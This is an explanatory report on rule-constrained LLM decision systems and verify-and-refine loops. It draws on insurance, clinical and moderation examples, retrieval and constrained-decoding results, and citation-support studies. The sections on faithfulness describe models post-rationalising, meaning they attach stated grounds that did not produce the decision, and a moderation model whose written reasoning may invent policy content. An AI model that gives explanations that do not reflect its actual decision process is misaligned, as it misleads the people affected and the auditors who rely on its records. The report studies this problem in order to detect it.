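# Rule-constrained generation and verify-and-refine loops: do they make language model decisions traceable and reliable?

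## What are rule-constrained generation and verify-and-refine loops?

Rule-constrained generation uses a large language model, a program that writes text one word fragment ("token") at a time, to decide individual cases under written rules. The system gives the model the rules and the facts of the case and asks for an answer that ties the decision to both. In a verify-and-refine loop, a second model, an ordinary program or a person checks the draft answer before the system releases it. If the check finds a fault, the system rewrites the answer or passes the case to a human. Developers propose or run such systems in medicine, law, insurance, public benefits and content moderation.

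A rule here is a written norm, such as a statute, a clinical guideline, a contract clause or a platform policy, that sets which decision follows from which conditions. A condition is a single proposition about the case, to be judged true, false or unresolved. An exception is a condition that switches off or overrides a rule that would otherwise apply. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on how models handle chains of exceptions, gives three reasons why such decisions are high-stakes. A mistake can deprive someone of a right, a benefit or money. A regulator or court may want an explanation that leads back to particular provisions. The rules also tend to offer several independent routes to the same result, through exemptions, waivers and overrides, so a reader who checks only the main route can easily go wrong.

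People want these systems to be reliable and interpretable. A reliable system makes the right decisions and catches wrong ones before releasing them. A system is interpretable if a person can see why it made a decision.

### A late claim for a flooded cellar

The small insurance case below illustrates the steps, using fictional clauses, dates and documents. It adapts a figure from Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), who introduce *RGDT-Bench*, a test set for models that must decide by rules and justify the result.

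- Clause 1: the insurer pays for water damage from a burst pipe, and does not pay for damage from rising groundwater.
- Clause 2: a claim must reach the insurer within 30 days of the damage. The insurer refuses later claims.
- Clause 3: Clause 2 does not apply where the insurer has excused the delay in writing.

The file contains a claim form that arrived on day 45, a letter from the insurer excusing the delay, and a surveyor's report finding that groundwater came up through the cellar floor and the pipes were intact. The insurer must pay if the policy covers the damage and the claim was either on time or excused. The insurer excused this late claim, but the policy does not cover groundwater, so the right decision is to refuse payment.

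The clauses follow a distinction in real insurance law. According to *Applying Waiver and Estoppel Principles to Insurance Contracts*, an article on Colorado law, a waiver may excuse late notice of a claim but generally cannot extend a policy to a risk it doesn't cover. The insurer's letter lifts the deadline but does not change Clause 1.

### From retrieval to record

The pipeline begins with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document store and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model answers. This is meant to improve reliability, by having the model work from the policy in force instead of what it learned in training, and interpretability, by giving readers passages to look up. Every later step depends on what the search returns, and a search for "late claim" may well return Clause 2 but miss Clause 3, which never uses the word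 "late".

Next the model judges each condition against the facts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) formalize this step in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*. Each condition c₁ to cₙ is satisfied, not satisfied, or unknown. An aggregation function A maps these states to a decision, D = A(c₁, …, cₙ), which is yes, no, or "insufficient evidence". In the cellar case, "excused" is satisfied but "on time" and "covered" are not, so A returns no. Without the surveyor's report, "covered" would be unknown and A would return "insufficient evidence".

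Real rules have many more than three conditions. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test set for insurance claims, breaks each claim into true-or-false judgments, grouped into modules for eligibility, the event and its cause, and coverage and exclusions, before any payout. A single disclosure clause can require separate judgments on whether the customer told the truth, whether an omission was intentional or grossly negligent, whether it affected the underwriting, and what the insurer already knew. Small questions should be easier to answer correctly than one large question, and a reader can find the judgment that was wrong.

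The model then writes the evidence chain, which links case facts and rule passages to the condition judgments, and those judgments to the decision. Zhao and colleagues call this expressed support a warrant, a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Many systems fix the chain's layout by constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a given format at each step of generation. The format can force the model to fill in a citation field for every judgment, but it cannot ensure that the citation is good. The chain is mainly meant to make the decision interpretable, although designers also hope that the model will decide better if it has to state its grounds first.

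To reach a decision, the model commonly either combines its own judgments in prose or passes them to a rule executor, a program or logic solver that applies encoded rules to structured facts. The executor always gives the same decision for the same input. It avoids errors in combining the judgments, and anyone can repeat its calculation, but mistakes the model made in judging the conditions still affect the decision.

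The next step is verification. In Moghaddam (2026), *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, the verifier is a fixed program. It rejects a draft unless every claim either points to at least one piece of evidence or is labelled as an assumption for human approval. The evidence must come from an authorised source, all mandatory checks must be present, no claims may directly conflict, and the origin of each generated part must be recorded. Moghaddam summarises this as "GenAI proposes; the validator disposes". Such a program can check structure exactly, but it cannot detect, for example, that the letter cited for a statement about groundwater is actually about a deadline. Catching that error requires a verifier that can interpret the text, usually another language model or a person.

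When a draft fails a check, the system either rewrites it in response to the finding, which is called refinement, or hands the case over. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which each candidate piece of evidence comes with a short list of permitted actions: answer, ask for clarification, or pass the customer to a human. Both refinement and handing over should raise reliability, the first by repairing errors and the second by keeping the system from guessing. If the system keeps the verifier's finding, a reader can also learn from it.

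The last step is to store the record, which helps later, when somebody appeals or an auditor looks for a recurring fault, but doesn't affect the decision just made. Moghaddam requires the record to include the versions of the model and the prompt (the instructions to the model), identifiers for the retrieved passages, and any human edits. An output is traceable when a reader can use this record to follow its stated grounds back to identified rules and case facts.

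Several of these steps serve both traceability and reliability, but a step can improve one without the other, so a better explanation should not be taken as evidence of a better decision. Running a model five times and taking the majority answer may make decisions more accurate without explaining them. A system can also produce an answer first and search for sources afterwards, which documents the answer better but does not make it more likely to be right. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, regard citations added this way as unfaithful by design, since the sources had no part in producing the answer.

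### Two refusals, four tests

Suppose two runs of such a system both refuse the cellar claim. Anyone who scores only the decisions gives both full marks, even though the traces give different reasons. In trace A, the claim is refused because it arrived on day 45, past the 30-day limit in Clause 2. In trace B, the insurer's letter excuses the delay under Clause 3, but the claim is refused because the surveyor found groundwater, which Clause 1 does not cover.

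Correctness depends only on whether the decision is the one that the rules in force require on the facts. A system that accepted the waiver and paid out without applying Clause 1 would make an incorrect decision. So would a system that retrieved last year's policy, if this year's version covered groundwater, even if each step of its reasoning from the old text was sound.

A statement has support when the passage it cites, as written, backs it up. Trace B's finding of groundwater would lose support if it cited the insurer's letter instead of the surveyor's report. The finding would still be true and the refusal still right, but a reader who checked the letter would find nothing about water.

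A trace is complete if it states every condition, exception and combination step that the rules require, and each agrees with the case. Trace A fails because it omits the waiver. Checking its two citations individually would not reveal the omission, because both are accurate. The omission doesn't change the outcome here, but in a similar case with a burst pipe, the same reasoning would lead to the refusal of a claim that the insurer owes. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that an error's effect depends on the other facts of the case. In their example, an application requires both residency and employment, so a mistaken judgment on residency reverses the decision only if the applicant has a job.

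The ground given for a refusal can matter even when the refusal is right. In *Potesta v. United States Fidelity & Guaranty Company* (Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia, 1998), an insurer refused a claim under an exclusion it later conceded was the wrong one, then relied on a different provision in court. The court held that implied waiver can stop an insurer from later raising a new technical ground, but not from arguing that there was no coverage. An insurer that sent out Trace A could therefore probably still rely on Clause 1. But by then the claimant would have answered with the letter, won the argument about the deadline, and expected to be paid.

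How much a complete trace must contain is debatable. A claims handler might write only "groundwater, not covered", since that ground is enough for a refusal. Zhao and colleagues ask for all the grounds in their reference answer, even where fewer would suffice. The fuller list can be useful in practice. If an appeal overturned the surveyor's finding, the insurer would need to know whether the claim still failed because of the deadline, which the short answer doesn't mention.

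A decision's stated grounds are faithful when they are the ones that produced it, so that changing them would change the decision. If the model refused because of the date on the claim form and then wrote out Trace B word for word as its reasons, that would be post-rationalisation, which means reaching an answer by other means and then attaching grounds that fit it. Wallat and colleagues illustrate this with the question of Germany's capital. A model may take "Berlin" from a retrieved document and cite that document, or it may recall "Berlin" from training and cite the same document because it agrees, and the output is identical in both cases.

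We can't tell them apart by reading, but an intervention may help. We could replace the surveyor's report with one that finds a burst pipe, keep everything else the same, and run the system again. If it still refuses the claim, lack of coverage did not produce the refusal. Even a faithful trace can describe bad reasoning. If Trace A is faithful and only the date mattered, the system would pay for the same uncovered groundwater damage on a claim that arrived on day 20.

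Each row of the table below passes three tests and fails one.

| Version of the refusal | Correctness | Support | Completeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace B, written from last year's policy when this year's covers groundwater | Fails | Passes | Passes, for the text retrieved | Passes |
| Trace B, with the insurer's letter cited for the groundwater | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
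| Trace A, where lateness did produce the refusal | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Trace B, attached to a refusal that the filing date produced | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

This is possible because each test compares a different pair of things. The test for correctness compares the decision with what the rules in force require, and the test for support compares a statement with its source. Testing completeness requires a list of everything the rules call for, which must come from outside the trace. Testing faithfulness requires access to the process that generated the answer, or at least a way to interfere with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that this process is not directly observable. Researchers therefore use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

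Published work does not always keep the four separate. Zhao and colleagues' "warrant completeness" requires a response to pass all five of their checks, on rule use, conditions, evidence, aggregation and outcome. It therefore covers correctness and much of support, but it does not test what caused the answer. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it both influenced the answer and supports the statement, so they have no name for a passage that influenced the answer without supporting it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that "faithfulness" has two uses: some authors mean agreement between output and input, while others mean agreement between the stated reasoning and the model's actual decision process. Here the word has only the second meaning.

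Plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, is a further property that is easy to mistake for any of the four. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because legal consequences can depend on it.

### One pipeline from 2026

Broszio, Hoffmann and Paschke (2026), in *Self-Reflective Chain-of-Thought (SRCoT)*, describe a complete loop of this kind for emergency medical services and incident control. It runs on a laptop, so a crew could use it without a network connection. The authors tried the prototype only on synthetic cases.

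The system keeps its information in four labelled stores: the local situation (such as available equipment and who may do what), curated background knowledge, lessons from past cases, and notes on the current case. The labels determine which information takes priority. A local operating procedure overrides general medical knowledge, and past experience may be used to suggest a check but not as evidence. A search program ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The model uses these passages to write a first draft, marking each missing value as "not specified" and listing follow-up questions. The system can use those questions for a second search, after which the model revises the draft.

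An optional component called the Judge then splits the draft into separate claims. For example, it might split a sentence recommending a drug for nausea into the claims that the drug suits the symptom and that nothing rules it out for this patient. The Judge searches the local procedures for each claim, records which passage goes with it, and lists missing critical facts, such as age or allergies. Based on these findings, fixed control rules determine whether the system releases the answer, searches again, revises the draft, or abstains and asks a human.

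In the formal design, a validator V(y, C, D) checks each draft y. It returns 1 if the draft meets the acceptance criteria C, given the local documents D, and 0 otherwise. If no draft passes within T rounds, the system must abstain or ask for what is missing. Broszio and colleagues say this is a design objective. Their prototype replaces V with written instructions to the model and a fallible Judge. They use the Judge for diagnostics and do not claim that its verdicts are true.

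Each run leaves a report with the retrieved passages, the drafts, the follow-up questions and, if the Judge was active, its map of claims to evidence and the resulting actions. If the cellar claim had gone through such a system, an auditor could see whether the search ever returned Clause 3 and whether the insurer's letter was among the case notes. If both were there and the final answer still read like Trace A, the auditor could tell that the failure happened somewhere after retrieval. The report would contain all the model's input and output text, but the auditor would still have to infer which inputs produced the refusal.

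## How are rules found and made to bind the model's answer?

Whether Clause 3 reaches the model depends partly on how developers prepare the rule text before any claim arrives. They cut the text into pieces, label them and build an index for a search program. They also decide how strictly the retrieved rules will limit what the model can write.

### Splitting the rule text

The simplest method cuts a document into passages of equal length, which can separate a rule from its exception. *De Jure* (Guliani, Gill and colleagues, 2026) instead splits regulations at their section marks. A language model then turns each section into a structured record of its citation, effective dates, defined terms and rules. Each rule has nine fields, including the required action, conditions, exceptions, penalties and original wording.

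For the cellar policy, the record for the 30-day deadline could list the insurer's written excuse as an exception only if Clause 3 were in the same section as the deadline. The model works on one section at a time, so it may well put an exception from another section in a separate record.

A second model scores the records on 19 criteria, and the first model rewrites any part that averages below 90%, up to three times. It repairs definitions before rules, because a wrong definition would distort every rule that uses the term. On US investment-adviser law, records from four models averaged between 4.74 and 4.85 out of 5, with the lowest scores for the rules. The judge model that guided the repairs also gave these scores, and no lawyer checked the records, so the scores are weak evidence that the conditions and exceptions are right.

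A list of exceptions inside one rule also doesn't show how separate rules affect each other. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, record this as a graph. Experts split the public policies of platforms such as Meta and YouTube into 93 "atomic rules", each roughly what this report calls a condition, and joined them by 92 labelled relations:

- Override: one rule replaces the default effect of another, as Clause 3 does with Clause 2.
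- Gating: one rule must hold before another applies.
- Threshold: one rule moves the point at which another takes effect.
- Independent: both rules matter to the case, but neither changes the other.

Lu and colleagues built the graph to test models, but a search program could also use such a graph. After finding the deadline, it could follow the override link to the waiver, even if the two clauses shared no words.

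### Finding the right rule

Most systems search by similarity. A program converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers called embeddings, then returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This finds text about the same subject, which may not be the text that governs the case. For example, a guideline's background discussion of overweight patients with a family history of diabetes may resemble a question about such a patient more closely than the one-line recommendation does.

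*ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), a chatbot for the American Diabetes Association's 2025 guideline, first uses a language model to assign the question to one section, such as diagnosis or diabetes in pregnancy. The program then collects everything in that section in a fixed order: numbered recommendations, then tables of diagnostic criteria, then narrative text. The order reflects clinical authority, not similarity to the question. A model writes the answer from this material, and a validation step rejects claims that don't cite a recommendation or table row. Any numerical threshold in the answer must match the source character for character. If the section doesn't contain enough evidence, the system declines to answer.

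Nananukul and Kejriwal's demonstration contains an error that these steps didn't prevent. The patient has a fasting glucose of 130 mg/dL. The system retrieves a recommendation that defines prediabetes as 100 to 125, and answers that 130 indicates prediabetes. But 130 is outside that range, and the guideline's threshold for diabetes is 126. None of the retrieved items listed in the paper gives the diabetes threshold. The range "100–125" would pass the character check, which compares the quoted number with the source but doesn't compare the patient's number with the range.

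The ClinicBot paper reports 96% accuracy on 30 questions, counting 19 fully correct answers (63%) and 10 that were right in substance but left out details. It doesn't compare ClinicBot with an ordinary similarity search, so we can't tell from the test how much the routing and the ordering contributed.

Designers must also choose how many rules to retrieve. Guliani and colleagues built two indexes of the US health-privacy rule, one from their own records and one from an earlier method's, and had a model answer 100 questions from each. A judge model preferred the answers based on their records in 73.75% of comparisons when the system retrieved one rule, 77.42% with five and 84.00% with ten. The advantage grew most on handling ambiguity, from 53.5% with one rule to 84.0% with ten. They attribute this to ambiguous questions needing several provisions together. That would fit a body of law with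 scattered exceptions, but the judge only compared the two sets of answers with each other, so the percentages don't establish that retrieving ten rules produces more correct answers than retrieving one.

### From a request to a hard limit

The weakest way to bind the model is to put the rules in its prompt and tell it to follow them. This doesn't force the model to comply, and it can raise or lower compliance. *SOCpilot* (2026) reports that, in a test on 200 real security incidents, adding policy text to the prompt improved compliance for GPT-5.2 and worsened it for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

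ClinicBot uses a stricter method, requiring a citation for each claim. A program can then reject a claim with no citation, though it still can't determine whether the cited rule supports the claim.

A stricter method gives the model a closed list of permitted decisions. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that pick an option from a list and attach a probability to it instead of writing text. One test, PluRule, uses pairs of Reddit comments. In each pair, one comment broke a named community rule and the other counts as compliant. The options are the community's rules plus "no rules broken", so the model can't invent a rule.

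The list can, however, leave out the right rule. In some runs, Mazzoni and Failla kept only the rules that appeared in similar past cases. On the PluRule test set, this raised Jev's overall accuracy from 53.6% to 58.2% because Jev cleared more of the compliant comments. But the share of violations for which it named the right rule fell from 43.9% to 28.7%. A platform that looked only at overall accuracy would have adopted the shorter list and missed more violations.

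Constrained decoding enforces a format or a list while the model is writing. At each step the model gives every possible next token t a probability p(t). The decoder sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the others so that they again add up to one:

p′(t) = p(t) / Z if t is allowed, and p′(t) = 0 otherwise,

where Z is the sum of p(t) over all allowed tokens. Suppose the model is filling in the field "Does the policy cover this damage?" for the flooded cellar, and the form allows only "yes" and "no". Then Z = 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80.

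| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625 |
| no | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 |
| perhaps | 0.20 | 0 |

The output is now certain to be a permitted label. But the right label is "no", and "yes" is still more likely by the same ratio of five to three, because the mask depends on the form and contains no information about the cellar.

A poorly chosen list of allowed answers can also hide the model's uncertainty. If the surveyor's report were missing, the model might give "unknown" a probability of 0.6, "yes" 0.3 and "no" 0.1. A form without an "unknown" option would rescale the other two to 0.75 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no". The stored record would then contain "yes" or "no" when it should show that the answer is unknown.

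### Does a fixed format cost accuracy?

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking cannot lower the probability of the right answer, provided that the constraint permits that answer and that the prompt, the expected format and the preceding reasoning stay the same. This is because masking divides the probability of each permitted token by Z, which is never more than 1. In the cellar example, the probability of "no" rises from 0.30 to 0.375. If the constraint also covers the reasoning, the proof no longer applies, and the effect depends on which lines of reasoning the constraint removes.

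Experiments give mixed results on how often practice matches the theory. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it separately. Six open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered mathematics, science and logic questions freely, then with a prompt that asked for a format such as JSON (a standard layout of labelled fields), and then with the same prompt plus masking to enforce the format. The request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy, or gained some, when the prompt only asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 15.9 points on average under enforcement, mainly in formats other than JSON.

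Nguyen and colleagues also blame the prompt. When they kept the prompt and the expected format the same, masking matched or improved accuracy across eleven open models. On one letter puzzle, it raised a small model's score from 60.7% to 66.1%.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Asking three models for JSON changed their accuracy only slightly, with some gains, while enforcing the grammar lowered it by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), enforcement raised one weak model's score from 0% to 75% but lowered that of a much larger model, Hermes-4-405B, from 92.5% to 35.0%.

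These losses don't refute the proof, which assumes that the reasoning stays the same. A grammar applied from the first token may prevent a model from working through the problem as it otherwise would. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason freely and format the result afterwards. A developer would still have to test the particular model, because the results vary so much and the main experiments used puzzles and exam questions, not insurance policies or clinical guidelines. Formatting afterwards also makes the decision harder to trace, because the record is then a summary of earlier reasoning and may leave out or change the grounds that mattered.

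### A model trained to read the policy

A conventional moderation classifier learns from thousands of posts that people have labelled as acceptable or not. It is not given the policy that the labellers followed, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that instead take both the policy and the content to judge as inputs, and return a conclusion with their reasoning (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). A developer can change the policy by editing its text. The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

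OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the results. In the main internal test, the models judged each text under several policies at once and got credit for a text only if every judgment was right. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking, then one of OpenAI's leading general models, and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. OpenAI made the larger model by further training gpt-oss-120b, which scored 32.5%, so the extra training added almost 14 points.

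A score of 46.3% may still mean that the model is usually right on each individual policy. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only about 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies each test item had. It notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard may be too slow and expensive to run on everything a platform publishes.

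The gains were smaller and less consistent on public tests. These tests used F1, a score out of 100% that balances missed violations against false alarms. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, the larger model scored 82.9% and GPT-5-thinking scored 79.8%. On ToxicChat, a set of chatbot queries, GPT-5-thinking scored higher, with 81.0% against the larger model's 79.3%.

All of these figures measure the model's decisions, not its explanations. OpenAI warns that the model's written reasoning can include invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was asked to apply. A moderator who relied on that reasoning could tell a user that a post broke a rule the policy doesn't contain. The tests for *AdaGuard* (2026), a more recent model for user-defined policies, cover whether it reaches the right verdict and identifies the right rule, but not whether its explanations are correct.

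### Does the written rule do the work?

A model that gives the right answer with a rule in its prompt may give the same answer without it. *LPG* (2026) tested this. With no policy, three models lost 12 to 20 points of accuracy because they called nearly everything safe. The experimenters then deleted only the rule that each piece of content broke, so that the right verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general model, switched its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised moderation model with the best F1 of the three under the full policy, switched in only 36%, so most of its verdicts evidently didn't depend on the deleted rule.

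In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared written rules with examples of past decisions. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and gave models either the platform's policy or posts that Bluesky had already moderated. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with examples. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. The sample contained only about 27 violations, so different answers on one or two posts could put examples ahead of the policy.

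Compared with short definitions of each label, the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. Supplying a policy doesn't help every model equally, though. Llama Guard 4, a safety model trained on a fixed list of harms, improved from 0.14 to 0.24 when given Bluesky's policy, but the general model Meta built it from scored 0.44 with the same policy.

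Majumdar and colleagues also asked two models to quote the rules behind their decisions. Each left about half of the policy's 177 rules uncited, which is not a fault in itself, since many rules may not have applied to these posts. But even an explicit policy can leave room for two defensible readings. When the models reached different decisions, they tended to cite different rules, and two annotators who compared the citations agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict on which model had the better support (a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

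Mazzoni and Failla found that past decisions played a larger role. They gave Jev the written rules, the five most similar past cases ("precedents"), or both. HateModerate, their other policy test, uses Facebook's 41 hate-speech rules. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Jev chose exactly the right rule or correctly found no violation.

| What Jev received | PluRule, six large communities | PluRule, test set | HateModerate |
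|---|---|---|---|
| All written rules | 52.7 | 48.4 | 29.4 |
| All written rules and precedents | 65.1 | 53.6 | 51.6 |
| Precedents only, with a shortened list of options | 72.5 | 58.3 | 50.9 |

With the written rules alone, Jev scored below the 50.0% that always answering "no rules broken" would earn on the PluRule test set. Jev did name the right rule for 35.3% of violations, while that strategy would find none, but its overall score is still poor for a system meant to apply written norms. The gains in the second row come from precedents, since the rules and the options stayed the same.

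Adding the written rules to the precedents, with the same shortened list, lowered the scores in the third row by 1.4, 0.1 and 0.1 points. In HateModerate, Jev scored slightly higher still, at 52.5%, when arbitrary codes replaced the policy names. Jev seems to have matched new cases to old ones while making little use of the rules' wording. This may not be true of models that write out their reasoning, or even of Laya, which gained much less from precedents and did worse with them in the six large communities.

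The two moderation studies seem to disagree about which examples help. Majumdar and colleagues' models flagged too many posts when given the most similar past cases, whereas Jev improved with them, even on Majumdar and colleagues' own posts. The way the examples were selected probably matters. Majumdar and colleagues supplied ten moderated posts for every type of violation but only ten safe posts in all, while Mazzoni and Failla took the five nearest cases regardless of outcome. Precedents also raise a problem for traceability. If a past decision determined the answer, a record that cites only the written rule omits the actual basis for it, and any inconsistency in past decisions carries over into new ones unnoticed.

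Even when a model uses the text of a rule, its answer may depend on the rule's wording as well as its meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that rewording a policy without changing its meaning flipped some verdicts. The model most sensitive to rewording under one policy was the least sensitive under another, so a developer can't assume that a model that is stable under one policy will be stable under others.

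### Single rules and combinations

Applying one rule is only part of the task. Lu and colleagues tested ten models that read text and images, all available by May 2026, on 2,166 moderation cases. The scores below are F1 averaged over the possible answers, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of cases where the model got every version right.

| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
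| Decide which single rules a case satisfies | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how the rules in a policy relate | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Judge whether the evidence is enough to decide | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide the same case correctly under every added context | 35.4 | 84.2 |

Lu and colleagues call the relations between rules the main bottleneck. This holds for the open-source models, the best of which scored 63.0 on single rules and 37.1 on relations. The evidence is weaker for the leading models, whose best scores trail the human experts by 21.9 points on both tasks. The relations task also includes only the policy text and no case, so it tests whether a model understands the structure of the rules but not whether it can use it.

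The test in the last row is closer to what a decision-making system has to do. It keeps the image and text the same but changes the stated audience or purpose, for example from general viewers to children, or from no stated purpose to medical education. Many models gave plausible answers to individual versions, but even the best model got all versions of a case right only about a third of the time. Giving models the rules and their relations explicitly had little effect on how well they judged whether the evidence was enough, changing scores by between −3.8 and +5.5 points.

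### Failures that start here

A missing rule is hard to notice because the system may still have enough text to produce an answer. ClinicBot declines to answer when its chosen section lacks evidence, but the diagnosis section supplied enough text for an answer about a glucose of 130 without supplying the threshold that decided the case. If the router picks the wrong section, the system can't retrieve the rules in the right one. When the model must choose from a closed list of retrieved rules, it can't choose one that retrieval missed.

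A search can return an outdated rule if nobody has updated the index. Effective dates, like those in Guliani and colleagues' records, let a program filter out old versions if the dates are right. But a model can also receive the new rule and still apply the old one. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a request to keep analytics data for 90 days, which the policy originally allowed. When the experimenters cut the limit to 30 days, the model still chose "policy compliant", although its separate safety verdict correctly changed to "unsafe". Ordinary accuracy scores can miss this error if most test cases have the same correct answer under both versions. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) therefore gives credit only when a model blocks an image under a strict policy and allows the same image under a permissive one.

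Retrieving a rule without its exception is the most deceptive of these failures. If the search returns Clause 2, the deadline, but not Clause 3, its waiver, the model can refuse the late claim with an accurate citation, a permitted label and a correctly formatted record. A verifier given only the retrieved passages will confirm that they support the refusal. To catch the omission, the verifier would have to search the policy again for anything that limits Clause 2. The index could also prevent the omission by returning both clauses together.

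## Does the evidence chain justify the decision?

An evidence chain justifies a decision only if its claims are supported and the chain is complete. Evaluators measure support and completeness separately. Both measures apply only to the written argument, so neither can show whether that argument led to the decision.

### Counting supported claims

To measure support, an evaluator splits an answer into claims and checks the sources cited for each one. Citation recall is the share of claims that their sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support their claim. Suppose a badly cited version of Trace B makes four claims about the flooded cellar:

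| Claim | Sources cited | Fully supported? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim arrived on day 45, after the 30-day limit | Claim form, Clause 2 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The insurer excused the delay, so the limit does not apply | Insurer's letter, Clause 3 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Groundwater came through the floor and the pipes were intact | Insurer's letter | No | 0 of 1 |
| The policy does not cover groundwater | None | No | None cited |

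Two of the four claims have full support, so recall is 50%. Four of the five citations help, so precision is 80%. Trace A makes only two claims, that the form arrived on day 45 and that the insurer refuses claims after 30 days. It cites the form and Clause 2, and it scores 100% on both measures even though it ignores the waiver. A developer who chose between the two traces on these scores would pick Trace A, which has the worse reasoning.

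The scores also depend on who or what judges whether a source supports a claim. People can do this, but slowly. In an entailment check, a model predicts whether the claim follows from a passage. In an exact-quote check, the system must copy the supporting words from the source, and an ordinary program searches the source for them. The program can reliably detect an invented quotation, but it can't tell whether a real one supports the claim.

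### Exact quotes in clinical answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied an exact-quote check and then a support check to the same answers in *Verifiable by Construction*. Fourteen models from six companies answered 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes. From each of 74 subsections of four American clinical guidelines, GPT-4o-mini had written a factual question, a patient case and a question about counselling a patient. Every model received the same guideline sections for a given question, so differences in retrieval could not affect the comparison. The models were prompted to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short passage copied from the guideline after each claim.

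A program checked that each quote appeared in the cited section, allowing for small formatting differences and ellipses. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then received the question, the claim and its quotes, and assessed whether the quotes supported every point in the claim. The table shows half of the models, and each figure is a percentage of all the claims the model made.

| Model | Claim has an exact quote | Quotes support the whole claim | Support exists in the quotes or the supplied sections | Quotes support the whole claim, revised prompt |
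|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 | 82.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 45.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 | 8.3 |

Most models could copy text accurately, but many of their quotes supported only part of the claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised counselling a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quote gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. Of the 401 cases in which Opus 5's quotes did not fully support its claims, 347 involved added details like this. Less often, models turned a weak recommendation into a strong one or applied a recommendation to too many patients. Only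 two quotes across all fourteen models contradicted their claims.

The missing evidence was usually in the supplied sections. When the experimenters asked the judge model to search them for the unsupported detail, it returned an exact passage in 316 of 345 cases for Opus 5. The fourth column of the table includes these recoveries and may be somewhat too high, because the final check confirmed each passage's wording but not that it supported the claim. Still, it suggests that most of these claims came from the guideline and that the models quoted too little of it.

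Writing style also affected the scores. More than half of Opus 5's quoted claims ran to 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's, and longer claims need more evidence. But length doesn't explain the whole difference, since among claims under 25 words, 81.0% of GPT-5.4's were fully supported, compared with 59.3% of Opus 5's. The prompt mattered too. It originally asked for a short passage, and when Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked instead for one that supported every point, Opus 5's score rose from 37.1% to 54.0%. A low score here can therefore mean that a model kept the passage short, as asked, and left out some of the evidence.

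The judge appears to have been slightly strict. Two of the study's authors labelled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts and agreed with it on 91.4% and 88.6% of them. Both accepted all 30 claims that it had rated fully supported, and most of their disagreements with it were over claims that only they considered fully supported. Another judge, Grok 4.3, was stricter still, finding full support for 65.9% of GPT-5-mini's quoted claims, compared with 79.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the large gap between quoting and supporting, which appeared with every judge and in two repeat runs.

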